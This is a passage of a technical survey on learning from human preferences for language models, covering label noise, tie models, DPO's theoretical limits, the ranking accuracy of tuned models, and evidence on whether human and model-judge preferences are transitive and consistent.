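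All these corrections assume that the flips are mistakes. But under the Bradley–Terry model, a label flip turns $\sigma(d)$ into $\sigma(-d)$, which is how an annotator with opposite tastes would vote. Ten per cent random flips therefore produce the same pairwise votes as a 10 per cent minority with the vector $-\beta$. If the minority is real, a developer who corrects for flips recovers the majority's utilities and discards the minority's. Repeat labels from the same annotators would distinguish the two cases, because random flips change between repeats while the minority votes the same way each time.

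Methods that look for individual bad labels face a similar problem. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) learns a weight for each comparison so that suspect ones count less. The researchers tested this method on labels flipped at random, depending on features, or mainly in clear-cut pairs. In one test, its relative error was 0.381, slightly lower than the 0.385 of a model with a built-in flip rate. However, they tuned every method on clean labels, which a developer with noisy data may not have.

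Reward models tolerate moderate label noise fairly well. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model scored 84.3 per cent on RewardBench after training on the original labels, and between 80.8 and 84.6 per cent after training on labels whose grades had shifted. Replacing labels at random lowered the score more, to 53.2 per cent when all the labels were random.

### Models with ties

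When annotators can declare a tie, the developer needs a model of when they do. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) adds two classic models to DPO. In the Rao–Kupper model, annotators declare a tie when the difference they perceive is smaller than a threshold $t$. If A's score exceeds B's by $d$, then

$$P(A\text{ wins})=\sigma(d-t),\qquad P(B\text{ wins})=\sigma(-d-t),$$

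and the rest are ties. The Davidson model makes the odds of a tie depend on the geometric mean of the two responses' weights:

$$P(A\text{ wins})=\frac{e^{d/2}}{e^{d/2}+e^{-d/2}+\nu},\qquad P(\text{tie})=\frac{\nu}{e^{d/2}+e^{-d/2}+\nu}.$$

The choice affects what a developer may do with ties. Suppose the true difference is 1 and annotators declare a tie 19.5 per cent of the time. Fitting the ordinary logistic loss gives these differences:

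| True model | Ties dropped | Ties split evenly |
|---|---|---|
| Rao–Kupper | 1.23 | 0.94 |
| Davidson | 1.00 | 0.78 |

Under the Davidson model, A's wins outnumber B's by $e^d$ to 1, where $d$ is A's utility minus B's, so dropping ties doesn't distort the estimate of $d$. Under the Rao–Kupper model, dropping ties exaggerates the difference because a narrow preference is more likely to be recorded as a tie.

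Both models treat a tie as evidence that the two responses are about equally good. This is wrong when an annotator declares a tie because they cannot follow either of two proofs. But ties do help distinguish opposed camps from indifference. If the votes on a pair are evenly split with very few ties, while ties are common on other evenly split pairs, indifference is an unlikely explanation.

*TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) trains on ties with a related extension of the Bradley–Terry model. It reports better results than DPO with two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, including on data without ties. The improvement on data without ties suggests that part of the benefit comes from something other than the information in the ties.

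### Preparing for wrong rankings

A whole ranking can be wrong in many more ways than a pair. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, avoid modelling the errors and prepare for the worst ones. Their loss assumes that an adversary may replace the annotator's ranking with any other, with a probability of up to $\rho$. If $L(r)$ is the Plackett–Luce loss for a ranking $r$ and $r^*$ is the annotator's ranking, the robust loss is

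$$(1-\rho)\,L(r^*)+\rho\,\max_r L(r).$$

Wu and colleagues prove that the worst ranking always lists the responses from the lowest score to the highest, so there is no need to try every ranking. With scores of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C, the ranking A, B, C has a loss of 0.72 and the reverse ranking has a loss of 3.72. With $\rho=0.1$, the robust loss for an annotator who ranked them A, B, C is therefore 1.02.

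The extra term penalises confident scores. For two responses and a majority share of $p$, the best score difference is the log-odds of $(1-\rho)p$, or zero if $(1-\rho)p$ is below one half. With $\rho=0.1$, a 90 per cent vote gives a difference of 1.45 instead of 2.20, and a 55 per cent vote gives a tie. Correcting for flips would increase the difference instead. If randomly flipping 10 per cent of votes had reduced a 90 per cent majority to 82 per cent, the corrected loss would restore the difference to 2.20, while the robust loss would reduce it further, to 1.04. The robust loss therefore makes a policy more cautious but does not recover the underlying utilities.

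Wu and colleagues tested the loss on UltraFeedback, with four ranked responses per prompt. They corrupted some training rankings by moving a lower-ranked response to the top. The table shows the rank correlation between an 8-billion-parameter model's rankings and clean test rankings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Corrupted rankings | DPO | Plackett–Luce | Robust, $\rho=0.05$ | Robust, $\rho=0.10$ |
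|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| 40% | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
| All | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

The smaller $\rho$ does slightly worse than the ordinary Plackett–Luce loss on clean data and clearly better only when every ranking is corrupted. The larger one does worse in all three rows. The developer therefore has to tune $\rho$, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge, but cannot tell from the rankings alone how many of them are mistakes.

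## Do the guarantees hold for the models that are actually trained?

The guarantees hold only in part for trained models. The guarantees so far assume that training can give every response any score, but a real model computes all its scores from a limited set of parameters, so changing one response's score also changes others. With such a model, the best fit can reverse a preference that every annotator shares, even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. Tuned language models also misorder many pairs, but much of that comes from the reference model and from incomplete training, which are separate from the choice of loss.

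### One set of weights for every response

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study reward models whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features. This is roughly what the last layer of a reward model computes. Each annotator has personal weights, and the developer looks for one set of weights to represent everybody, a problem they call linear social choice. They propose two basic requirements, or axioms:

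- Pareto optimality: if every annotator prefers A to B, A gets the higher score.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if the majority preferences form an order that some weights can produce, the scores follow that order.

The logistic fit meets the first requirement when scores are unrestricted and comparisons are balanced, because a response that everyone prefers to another gets a higher Borda score. Ge and colleagues prove that with fixed features, the usual convex losses, including the logistic and hinge losses, can violate both requirements, even if every annotator ranks every response.

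Their proof uses six responses, but a smaller example shows the cause. Suppose the features are length and quality of evidence, both measured relative to response C, and no annotator makes errors. Eighty per cent of the annotators give length a weight of 1 and evidence a weight of 4. The others give length a weight of −1 and ignore evidence.

| Response | Length | Evidence | Utility, 80% of annotators | Utility, 20% of annotators |
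|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 6 | −2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 5 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

If annotators compare only A, B and C, and compare each pair equally often, A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with 80 per cent of the votes. The best-fitting weights are 0.97 for length and 0 for evidence. Most annotators think B is much better than C and A only slightly better than B, but both comparisons have the same vote split, so the fit gives no weight to B's evidence. The fitted model then scores D at −0.97, below C, although everyone prefers D to C.

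Adding D to the comparisons fixes this and puts D about 1 above C. Now suppose we replace D with a response much closer to C, with a length of −0.1 and evidence of 0.05. Everyone still prefers it to C, and annotators now compare all six pairs equally often. The fitted weights are 0.52 for length and 0.65 for evidence, which put C ahead by 0.02. Moderate weights give two such similar responses nearly equal scores, so ordering them correctly reduces the loss less than fitting the other pairs does.

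Fitting only the majority's choice in each pair, as Duchi and colleagues recommend for a different problem, restores pairwise majority consistency but not Pareto optimality. Ge and colleagues prove that no method that uses only the majority winner of each pair can guarantee Pareto optimality here. In their construction, one response beats all the others, but its features lie so close to the middle that no weights can rank it first. Some other response must rank above it, and the majority results are not enough to determine which ones everybody considers worse.

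Dropping the convex surrogate does not solve the problem either, because choosing the weights that misorder the fewest judgments can also violate Pareto optimality. Ge and colleagues recommend building the order from the top. Their method fills each position with the response that wins the most majority contests, among those that some weights can put there without contradicting a unanimous preference. It satisfies both axioms and requires solving only a manageable number of small optimisation problems. But it recovers only an order, and a single careless vote can remove a unanimous preference.

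Averaging the annotators' utilities would avoid this fault, because any such average agrees with every unanimous preference. In this example, the average weights are 0.6 for length and 3.2 for evidence. The fault arises from fitting votes that do not record how strong a preference is. Real reward models also learn their features, so they have more freedom than the model in this example, but they must still score an unlimited variety of responses with a finite network.

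### A guarantee for a limited class

In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong look for a guarantee that applies to a particular class of models. Let $R(h)$ be the share of judgments that a scoring function $h$ misorders and $R_\varphi(h)$ its surrogate loss, with stars for the lowest values that any model in the class can reach. The guarantee they want is

$$R(h)-R^{*}+M\ \le\ \Gamma\big(R_\varphi(h)-R_\varphi^{*}+M_\varphi\big),$$

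where $\Gamma$ is a function that never decreases. The terms $M$ and $M_\varphi$ measure how much better the class could do if it could use a different model for each pair. If the class contains every possible function, both terms vanish. The bound then implies Fisher consistency, provided that $\Gamma(t)$ shrinks to zero with $t$.

They prove that no useful $\Gamma$ exists for the standard losses if the class is equicontinuous, can order any single pair correctly, and includes a model that scores everything zero. They call a class equicontinuous if, for any $\varepsilon>0$, there are a prompt and two different responses that no model in the class scores more than $\varepsilon$ apart. Near-synonyms are the natural example.

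The proof needs only one pair of responses, whose scores can differ by at most $\varepsilon$, say 0.01, and it assumes that everyone prefers the second. A model that scores everything zero has a logistic loss of 0.693, while the best model in the class has a loss of 0.688. The zero model still counts as wrong every time, because the paper's definition resolves ties in favour of the first response. Shrinking $\varepsilon$ brings the two losses arbitrarily close, so the bound guarantees only that the error is at most 100 per cent.

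The theorem rules out a single rate that converts a small excess loss into a small ranking error for every possible dataset. This is narrower than the abstract's claim that minimising the surrogate to zero can leave the ranking error arbitrarily high. On the pair in the proof, the loss cannot get close to zero, and a model that reached the lowest possible loss would order the pair correctly.

For ordinary pairs, the excess loss gives a useful bound on how many are in the wrong order. Suppose annotators agree on every pair and the model can score the two responses in any pair 2 apart, in either direction. Each misordered pair then has a loss at least 0.57 above the lowest the model could reach on it. If the average excess is 0.05, at most 9 per cent of pairs are in the wrong order. The worst case therefore matters to the extent that a dataset contains pairs the model can hardly tell apart.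 These may include important pairs, such as two medical answers that differ by one digit in a dose.

Mohri and Zhong also give an exception that may cover language models. If the dataset is finite, its labels never conflict, and the model can order all the pairs correctly and multiply its scores by any factor, then minimising the logistic loss also minimises the ranking error. A class of models that can scale its scores without limit is not equicontinuous, because scaling can make any difference between scores as large as we like. The paper describes language models both as equicontinuous and as having unbounded scores. The first description probably fits better when training is short or changes few parameters, and the second when training is long.

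### Does a margin help?

One way to restore the bound is to require every model in the class to separate every pair by at least a margin $\gamma$. With the logistic loss, the excess error is then at most the excess loss divided by $\beta\gamma$. But a neural network cannot meet this requirement if its preferred response in a pair changes with the prompt, because the score difference must pass through zero as the prompt changes gradually.

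The practical version puts the margin in the loss instead. If the annotator's choice leads by $d$, the shifted logistic loss is $-\log\sigma(d-\gamma)$, which is still large when $d$ is less than $\gamma$. Mohri and Zhong prove that the excess error is then at most the excess shifted loss divided by $\log(1+e^{\gamma})$, plus a term for the model's inability to reach the margin. On the near-identical pair from their proof, which motivated the margin, that extra term is 0.994 when $\gamma=1$, so the bound still allows an error of more than 99 per cent. The theorem of Duchi and colleagues about convex losses on longer lists also still applies when the margin is in the loss.

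The extra term depends on the shape of the loss. Suppose the model can separate responses by at most 1 and the margin is 2. The term is then 0.62 for the logistic loss and 0.30 for the cubic hinge loss, which is $\max(0,1-d)^3$ before the shift. This is why Mohri and Zhong favour losses that rise steeply for misordered pairs. But steeper losses also make wrong labels more harmful. If the model correctly puts a response ahead by 3 but the label says otherwise, the logistic loss is about 3 and the cubic hinge loss is 64.

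In a test on the HH-RLHF dataset with a margin of 1, ranking accuracy was 71.6 per cent for the logistic loss, 94.5 per cent for the squared loss and 99.7 per cent for the cubic hinge loss. The labels in HH-RLHF follow two different standards, so near-perfect agreement with them probably reflects memorised labels more than better judgment.

A margin also changes what the loss recovers. When one of two responses gets 60 per cent of the votes, a margin of 1 raises the score difference that minimizes the loss from 0.41 to 0.73. At 90 per cent, it raises the difference from 2.20 to 3.10. The scores still rank the responses correctly, but their differences are no longer the log-odds, and no single rescaling would correct both.

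If annotators are indifferent between two responses and the developer has many votes on the pair, the shifted loss still correctly gives a tie. But most preference datasets have one vote per pair, and when annotators are indifferent, that vote is random. The ordinary logistic loss already pushes the scores apart in favour of the response that got the vote, and a margin of 1 makes that push 46 per cent stronger when the scores are equal.

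Mohri and Zhong share the worry that a fixed margin forces the model to invent differences between synonyms. Their structure-aware loss, SA-DPO, makes the margin proportional to how different the responses are:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta h-\tau\,\Delta(y,y')\big).$$

Here $\Delta h$ is the log-ratio in the DPO loss, $\tau$ sets the size of the margin, and $\Delta(y,y')$ is a distance between the responses, such as one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent their meaning). This is sensible for paraphrases, but textual distance is a poor guide to whether people are indifferent between two responses. They may like two very different poems equally, and they care a great deal about a wrong digit in a dose, even though it barely changes the text.

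One experiment seems to contradict the motivation for SA-DPO. On 100 pairs of near-synonyms, ordinary DPO ended with a loss of 0.17 and an average score difference of about 1.7. SA-DPO ended with a loss of 0.003 and a difference of about 6.3, so it separated the synonyms more. Mohri and Zhong attribute DPO's higher loss to a margin it enforces on identical pairs, but ordinary DPO has no margin, and the two losses are the same when the distance between responses is zero.

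The results on ordinary data are better. The table shows how many held-out UltraFeedback pairs an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model ordered correctly. SimPO is a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and uses a fixed margin.

| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| More different half | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
| More similar half | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| Most ambiguous fifth | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |

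On a second dataset with another model, SA-DPO beat DPO by about 2 points on both halves. An automatic judge also rated its answers above DPO's on 58.5 per cent of 200 prompts. Margins therefore seem to help in practice, especially on the most similar pairs. The theory does not explain this well, because SA-DPO's margin is smallest for those pairs.

### When the policy cannot express the reward

DPO is further limited because its scores must come from a policy. The first section's argument that DPO finds the optimal policy assumed the policy could give every response any probability. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) drops that assumption but keeps the other conditions favourable: annotators share one utility, their votes follow the Bradley–Terry model, data are unlimited, and training finds the exact minimum.

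DPO still finds the closest match to the vote shares in KL divergence, but only among the rewards that the policy class can express. It weights each pair by $n_{ij}$, the number of times annotators compared responses $i$ and $j$. If the true utility is not among the expressible rewards, these counts determine which pairs the policy fits well.

Their example has three responses with utilities of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It can therefore raise response 1 relative to response 3 only by lowering response 2, the best one. Working out the slope of the loss at the reference policy, $\theta=0$, shows that DPO moves the wrong way when

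$$n_{13}>2\,n_{12}+1.65\,n_{23}.$$

With $\beta=1$, the results are:

| Training | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, equal counts | 21% | 48% | 31% | 1.17 |
| DPO, 1 and 3 compared ten times as often | 47% | 21% | 32% | 0.90 |
| Reward model, then KL-penalised training | 9% | 66% | 25% | 1.42 |

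With uneven counts, DPO makes the best response less likely and leaves users worse off than no training. Poor coverage does not cause this, since the reference policy gives every response the same probability. The last row uses the same limited policy but adds a separate reward model that can represent the true utilities. The policy then does much better because it maximises utility directly and does not have to reproduce every vote share.

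This comparison favours the two-step method, because a real reward model is also a limited network and can misorder responses in the way Ge and colleagues describe. But it shows that DPO and reward modelling, which agree for an unlimited policy, can produce different results for a real one. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) also finds that the two can converge to very different policies, depending on where the chosen and rejected responses come from.

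AuxDPO, the remedy proposed by Gopalan and colleagues, adds an extra number to each response's score during training. These numbers account for the part of the utility the policy cannot represent, and a constraint keeps them from accounting for anything that should change the policy. In the example, this means giving responses 1 and 2 the same bonus over response 3. A bonus of 1.5 with $\theta=-0.5$ fits all the votes exactly, whatever the counts, and gives an average utility of 1.20. That is still below 1.42, because the method matches the two-step result only when $\beta$ is large.

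In one test, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model answered 25.4 per cent of the exam questions in MMLU-Pro correctly before training on UltraFeedback, 27.1 per cent after training with DPO and 39.3 per cent after training with AuxDPO. The gain with AuxDPO is large, but the true utility is unknown in this test, so the result cannot show that the gain came from correcting this fault.

### How often do tuned models rank pairs correctly?

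Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, checked whether tuned models give the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. Most of the models they tested did so for fewer than 60 per cent of pairs in common datasets. On one validation set, four models, including Llama 2 Chat and Zephyr, did so for only 40 to 42 per cent. Long responses have low probabilities, and annotators often choose the longer one, so adjusting for length raised the figures to 53 or 54 per cent, barely better than chance.

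Some of these errors would remain even if training were perfect, because the optimal policy only multiplies the reference model's odds by $e^{d/\beta}$, where $d$ is the score difference. Suppose the preferred response is 1,000 times less likely than the alternative under the reference model, 60 per cent of annotators prefer it, and $\beta=0.1$. The score difference is then 0.41, which multiplies the odds by about 58, so the preferred response is still 17 times less likely under the optimal policy. DPO's implicit reward is still exactly right. The policy's probabilities and its implicit rewards can therefore rank the same pair differently, and only the rewards estimate utility. Chen and colleagues focus on the probabilities because they determine what the model writes.

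The same rule, applied to the same validation set, gives the accuracy that a perfectly trained model would reach. For typical values of $\beta$ this was 93 to 99 per cent, while the trained models reached 40 to 42 per cent. The objective therefore explains little of the shortfall. The rest could come from limited models, incomplete training, or differences between this dataset and the ones the models trained on.

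Chen and colleagues found that DPO rarely reverses a pair that the reference model has in the wrong order, and proved that even mild errors of this kind can be very hard to correct. For example, the log-probabilities of two long responses can easily differ by 50. If the reference model favors the wrong response by that much and $\beta=0.1$, reversing the pair takes an implicit reward difference of 5, at which point the loss on the pair is below 0.007. The policy would therefore still prefer the wrong response at a loss as low as 0.01.

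The DPO models that Mohri and Zhong trained in 2026 ordered between 59 and 77 per cent of held-out pairs correctly, depending on how similar the responses were. These figures do not show that the problem has shrunk since 2024, because Mohri and Zhong appear to have measured accuracy with the scores that each loss trains, whereas Chen and colleagues used the policy's probabilities. The labels in UltraFeedback also come from a language model, so high accuracy there means agreement with that model, not necessarily with people.

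### A lower loss is not always a better policy

A policy can also order every training pair correctly and still be bad. Suppose annotators compare only A and B, and everyone prefers A. The reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 40, 40 and 20 per cent. Training changes them to 10, 1 and 89 per cent. With $\beta=1$, the DPO loss on the pair falls from 0.69 to 0.10, because A is now ten times as likely as B. But the policy now mostly gives C. This is not a failure of the loss or the optimiser, because the data contain no information about C.

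This resembles a known problem in real training. According to *Surgical Post-Training* (2026), the implicit reward of chosen responses stops rising late in DPO training, while that of rejected responses falls sharply. The probability that rejected responses lose does not necessarily go to good responses. Some developers add a term that directly rewards raising the chosen response's probability, but *Rethinking DPO* (2025) finds that this term often comes to dominate training. It also finds that another common fix, penalizing any drop in that probability, has much the same weaknesses as DPO.

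Zhang and Ranganath show that a lower DPO loss need not mean a higher win rate, even if the developer keeps sampling new pairs from the current policy. Methods that maximise a reward do not have this mismatch, since improving the objective improves the win rate or brings the policy closer to the reference model, but they are hard to optimise. In experiments with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, Zhang and Ranganath replaced the learned reward model with the judge they used to measure win rates. This removes any error in the reward and should have improved performance, but in one setting on HH-RLHF, the win rate against the starting model fell from 69 to 50 per cent.

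Zhang and Ranganath therefore recommend running reward-based training several times with different random seeds. For DPO, they recommend choosing which version of the policy to keep by win rate rather than loss.

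## Do people have a coherent utility to recover?

People are fairly consistent when one response is clearly better, but no single utility accounts for all of a person's judgments. Some of the inconsistency is random and averages out with enough data. Some of it depends on which other responses are shown with the one being judged, or on the form of the question, and more data of the same kind will not remove it.

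To have a utility, a person must be coherent in three ways. If they prefer A to B and B to C, they must also prefer A to C, because a utility ranks options by a single number. Their preference between A and B must stay the same whatever else is on the list. Their ratings, pairwise choices and rankings must also agree with each other.

### Do individuals choose in circles?

In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) tried to get individuals to make cyclical choices. Eighteen Harvard undergraduates chose between gambles in a first session, and the eight whose choices showed signs of a cycle came back for five weekly sessions. Each chose 20 times between every pair of five gambles, which ran from *a* (a 7/24 chance of $5.00) to *e* (an 11/24 chance of $4.00). One student chose *a* over *b* 75 per cent of the time, *b* over *c* 85 per cent, *c* over *d* 80 per cent and *d* over *e* 85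 per cent, but chose *a* over *e* only 15 per cent of the time. Six of the eight had cycles in their majority choices.

The students saw the chance of winning only as a sector of a disc, so small differences were hard to judge. They mostly chose by payoff when the odds of two gambles were close, and by odds when they were far apart. An annotator could easily do something similar. Suppose answers A, B and C contain zero, one and two factual errors, and the answers with more errors are better written. An annotator who overlooks a difference of one error, and then goes by style, will prefer C to B and B to A, but will notice the difference of two errors and prefer A to C.

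Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object that majorities of one person's choices can form a cycle even if that person's preferences never do. They describe an academic adviser who meets a student at whichever of three places, A, B or C, is nearest to that day's classroom. On any given day, her ranking of the places is transitive. But she teaches in three buildings equally often, so over many days she prefers A to B two thirds of the time, B to C two thirds of the time, and C to A two thirds of the time, which is Condorcet's cycle.

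If a person always chooses according to some ranking, even one that changes from moment to moment, the choices must satisfy

$$P(A\succ B)+P(B\succ C)-P(A\succ C)\le 1.$$

The limit on circular votes from an earlier section also applies to one person's repeated choices. The adviser's total is exactly 1, the most that a mixture of rankings can produce. Someone who chooses A over B and B over C 90 per cent of the time each, and A over C 70 per cent of the time, looks more orderly, but their total is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, which is over the limit.

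The highest total for Tversky's student above is 1.15, which could easily occur by chance with 20 choices per pair. Regenwetter and colleagues found that only one of the eight students exceeded the limit significantly. They also tested 18 unscreened students, each on three sets of five gambles. One student exceeded the limit significantly, on two of the sets. In 107 data sets that pooled many people's choices, there were four significant violations, about as many as chance would produce. The pooled data are weaker evidence, because opposite cycles in two people's choices would cancel out.

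These results show that the choices are compatible with transitive preferences, but not that the preferences are transitive. A person with a fixed circular preference who made errors a third of the time would also choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each two thirds of the time. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, also disputes the assumption that people draw a new preference at random for every choice.

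Even if Regenwetter and colleagues are right, a person whose ranking keeps changing has no single ranking for a developer to recover. Such an annotator produces the same votes as a population of annotators who disagree, so the earlier results about disagreement also apply to that one annotator. With balanced comparisons, the logistic fit orders responses by the annotator's own Borda scores.

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, use response times to separate cycles from noise. People choose faster when their preference is strong, and make more errors when it is weak, so errors tend to be slow. Let $F_{AB}(t)$ be the share of a person's choices of A over B that took no longer than $t$. The paper proves that the person prefers A, whatever the distribution of the noise, if

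$$P(A\succ B)\,F_{AB}(t)\ \ge\ P(B\succ A)\,F_{BA}(t)\quad\text{for all }t,$$

with strict inequality for some $t$. In other words, A must be ahead at every deadline.

They applied the test to two existing experiments on lotteries, with 60 and 30 participants. Among the loops of lotteries where the test settled every preference, an average of 19.2 per cent were circular in one experiment and 13.8 per cent in the other. The typical cycle resembles Tversky's. People accept a series of small cuts in the payoff for slightly better odds, and then accept much worse odds for a large payoff, returning them to where they started. The proof relies on the strong assumption that the strength of a preference at a given moment fully determines how long the choice takes, but the result is still better evidence of real cycles than choice frequencies alone could provide.

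Attempts to repeat Tversky's experiment have had mixed results. According to *Risky decision making* (2016), several recent studies did not reproduce the pattern. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications and found many individuals whose majority choices formed predictable cycles. Regenwetter and colleagues reject such cycles as a criterion for intransitivity.

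Cycles become common when researchers design the options to produce them. Suppose lottery A pays 2, 4 or 9 with equal chances, B pays 1, 6 or 8, and C pays 3, 5 or 7. A pays more than B five times out of nine, and the same is true of B against C and of C against A. A person who picks whichever lottery will probably pay more therefore chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, built lotteries on this principle and found that a cycle could be the most common pattern of choice.

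Circular preferences therefore exist, though most of the loops in the response-time study were consistent. They are a particular risk when successive options differ only slightly, as they may when a developer keeps sampling new responses during preference tuning. If annotators overlook small losses of accuracy, they could prefer each new response to the one before it and still prefer the original to the final one.

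### What else is on the list

Consumer researchers described two effects of context on choice in the 1980s. In the decoy effect, an option becomes more popular when the choices also include a clearly worse version of it. In the compromise effect, an option becomes more popular when it is the middle choice between two extremes.

The decoy effect also contradicts models other than Plackett–Luce. If everyone picks the option with the highest utility, and the distribution of tastes and errors doesn't depend on which options are listed, then adding an option can take votes from the others but can't give them any. The mixture models in an earlier section, which sort annotators into types, make both assumptions, so they can't explain a decoy effect however many types they include.

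Suppose annotators are evenly split between A and B. The developer adds D, a copy of A with an obvious mistake, and now 60 per cent pick A, 40 per cent pick B and nobody picks D. The pairwise loss gives A and B equal scores, while the softmax loss on the lists of three puts A ahead of B by $\log 1.5$, or 0.41. Both fits correctly describe what annotators did, and there is no more reason to treat one score difference as the utility difference than the other.

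Lists of responses from a single model often contain flawed near-copies of one another, so decoys may be common. Decoys counteract the vote splitting described earlier. Full rankings fix vote splitting but not the effect of decoys, because the annotator still sees D while deciding between A and B. Randomly varying the rest of the list would only average this effect over the lists the developer happened to use.

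Butler and Pogrebna found similar systematic effects with lotteries. When choosing from a larger set, people did not always pick the option that their choices from smaller sets implied.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) showed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India 20 prompts each, with four chatbot responses per prompt. On most prompts, two responses expressed opposite values, such as tradition and secular reasoning, a third was balanced, and the fourth was a language model's default answer. People differed widely within every country, but their average scores clustered around the balanced position. This may reflect moderate views, but it may also be partly a compromise effect, because the balanced response was always listed with two extremes. Leaving one extreme off some lists would have helped separate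 the two explanations.

### Prices, ratings and choices

The best-known inconsistency between question formats is the preference reversal, which the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic demonstrated in the early 1970s. Their participants considered two bets, one with a high chance of a small win and the other with a low chance of a large win. Many chose the first bet but set a higher price on the second. If people used the same utility for both tasks, they would also set the higher price on the bet they chose.

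A common explanation is that people pay more attention to the payoffs when they price a bet, because a price is also an amount of money, and more attention to the chance of winning when they choose between bets. Lichtenstein and Slovic later argued that people often construct a preference when asked for it. On this view, there may be no stored utility for either question to measure.

People can construct their preferences when asked without those preferences being arbitrary. Almost everyone would prefer the larger of two payments at the same odds, however a researcher asked. Construction matters most when options involve a trade-off people have never had to settle, such as how much extra detail makes up for a duller style.

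Preference reversals cast further doubt on Whitfill and Slocum's proposal to fit scores to the payments annotators name, since nothing shows that prices reflect a person's utility better than choices do. The same doubt applies to ratings from 1 to 7, because an annotator who rates a response alone may notice different things from one who sees it next to another.

### How consistent are annotators?

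The contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time. A developer can't tell how much of such disagreement is a difference of taste without also knowing how often people give the same answer when asked the same question again.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test in which ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0 per cent of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9 per cent when they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6 per cent when they had called it slightly better. Random error around a utility would produce a difference in this direction, but so could chance in a sample this small.

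If every pair were equally hard and the two judgments were independent, 68 per cent agreement would mean that people picked their usual favourite 80 per cent of the time. Two people with identical tastes would then also agree 68 per cent of the time. The InstructGPT figure comes from a different task and different people, so the two figures can't be compared directly. Still, annotators could disagree this much without differing in taste.

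Because slight preferences were unstable, the researchers tested their models only on pairs with strong preferences. This makes the labels less noisy but changes what they measure. Dropping slight preferences tends to exaggerate the remaining differences, as dropping ties did under the Rao–Kupper model.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large project to clean preference data, lists common sources of contradictory labels, including near ties between answers that differ mainly in style, subjective tasks with several defensible answers, and conflicts between groups of annotators. Labels from people alone reached 81 per cent agreement on objective tasks and 76 per cent on subjective ones. Adding language models and retrieval of similar examples raised these figures to 93 and 84 per cent. The gain on objective tasks probably reflects fewer mistakes, but agreement on subjective tasks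 can also rise because the process steers everyone towards the same defensible answer.

Most datasets can't show whether annotators disagree about the same responses. Zhang and colleagues compare their own dataset, Community Alignment, with two earlier ones:

| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
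| Median comparisons per annotator | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

Community Alignment shows disagreement on a single prompt, but ten annotators give only a rough estimate of the vote share, with a standard error of up to 16 percentage points. It also can't show whether an individual's preferences are circular, because annotators pick the best of four responses. Each pick implies three comparisons with the same winner, which can't form a loop.

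The dataset addresses another problem. People cannot express a preference for a response they are never shown. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four responses independently from each of 21 models, an average of only 15 per cent of lists included a response that reflected traditional values. Asking one model to write four responses with diverse values raised this to 60 per cent. In a test where a language model acted as both annotator and judge, models fine-tuned on the more varied lists learned to express the target values far better.

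This method makes the scores harder to interpret. The responses on a list are no longer independent draws, so the theorem that the logistic fit follows Borda scores does not apply to these data.

### Circular judgments by model judges

Language models now supply many preference labels, and researchers can easily ask one model about every pair. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports that the judgments of one small Llama 3 model were circular in 10.8 per cent of cases. A judge that tossed a coin for every pair would produce a cycle in 25 per cent of triples.

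Such a rate doesn't by itself show that a judge lacks a consistent ranking. If a judge has a fixed ranking but picks the better response in each pair only 80 per cent of the time, as in the calculation above, noise alone would make 16 per cent of triples circular.

Some large collections of human preference labels can't be used to test whether people's preferences are cyclic. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) compiles 1.3 million human comparisons of long answers to questions. Many come from Reddit and Stack Exchange, and in these one comment counts as better than another if it was posted later but has a higher vote total. Because the higher total always wins, these comparisons can't form a cycle within a discussion, even if the voters' own preferences do.

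The judging format also affects how often cycles appear. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) finds that GPT-4o tends to favour whichever response comes first. A judge that always did so would produce a cycle if it saw A before B, B before C and C before A. If the judge instead rates each response separately and the researcher compares the average ratings, a cycle is impossible because each response has a single number. This doesn't show that the judge would be consistent if it compared pairs.

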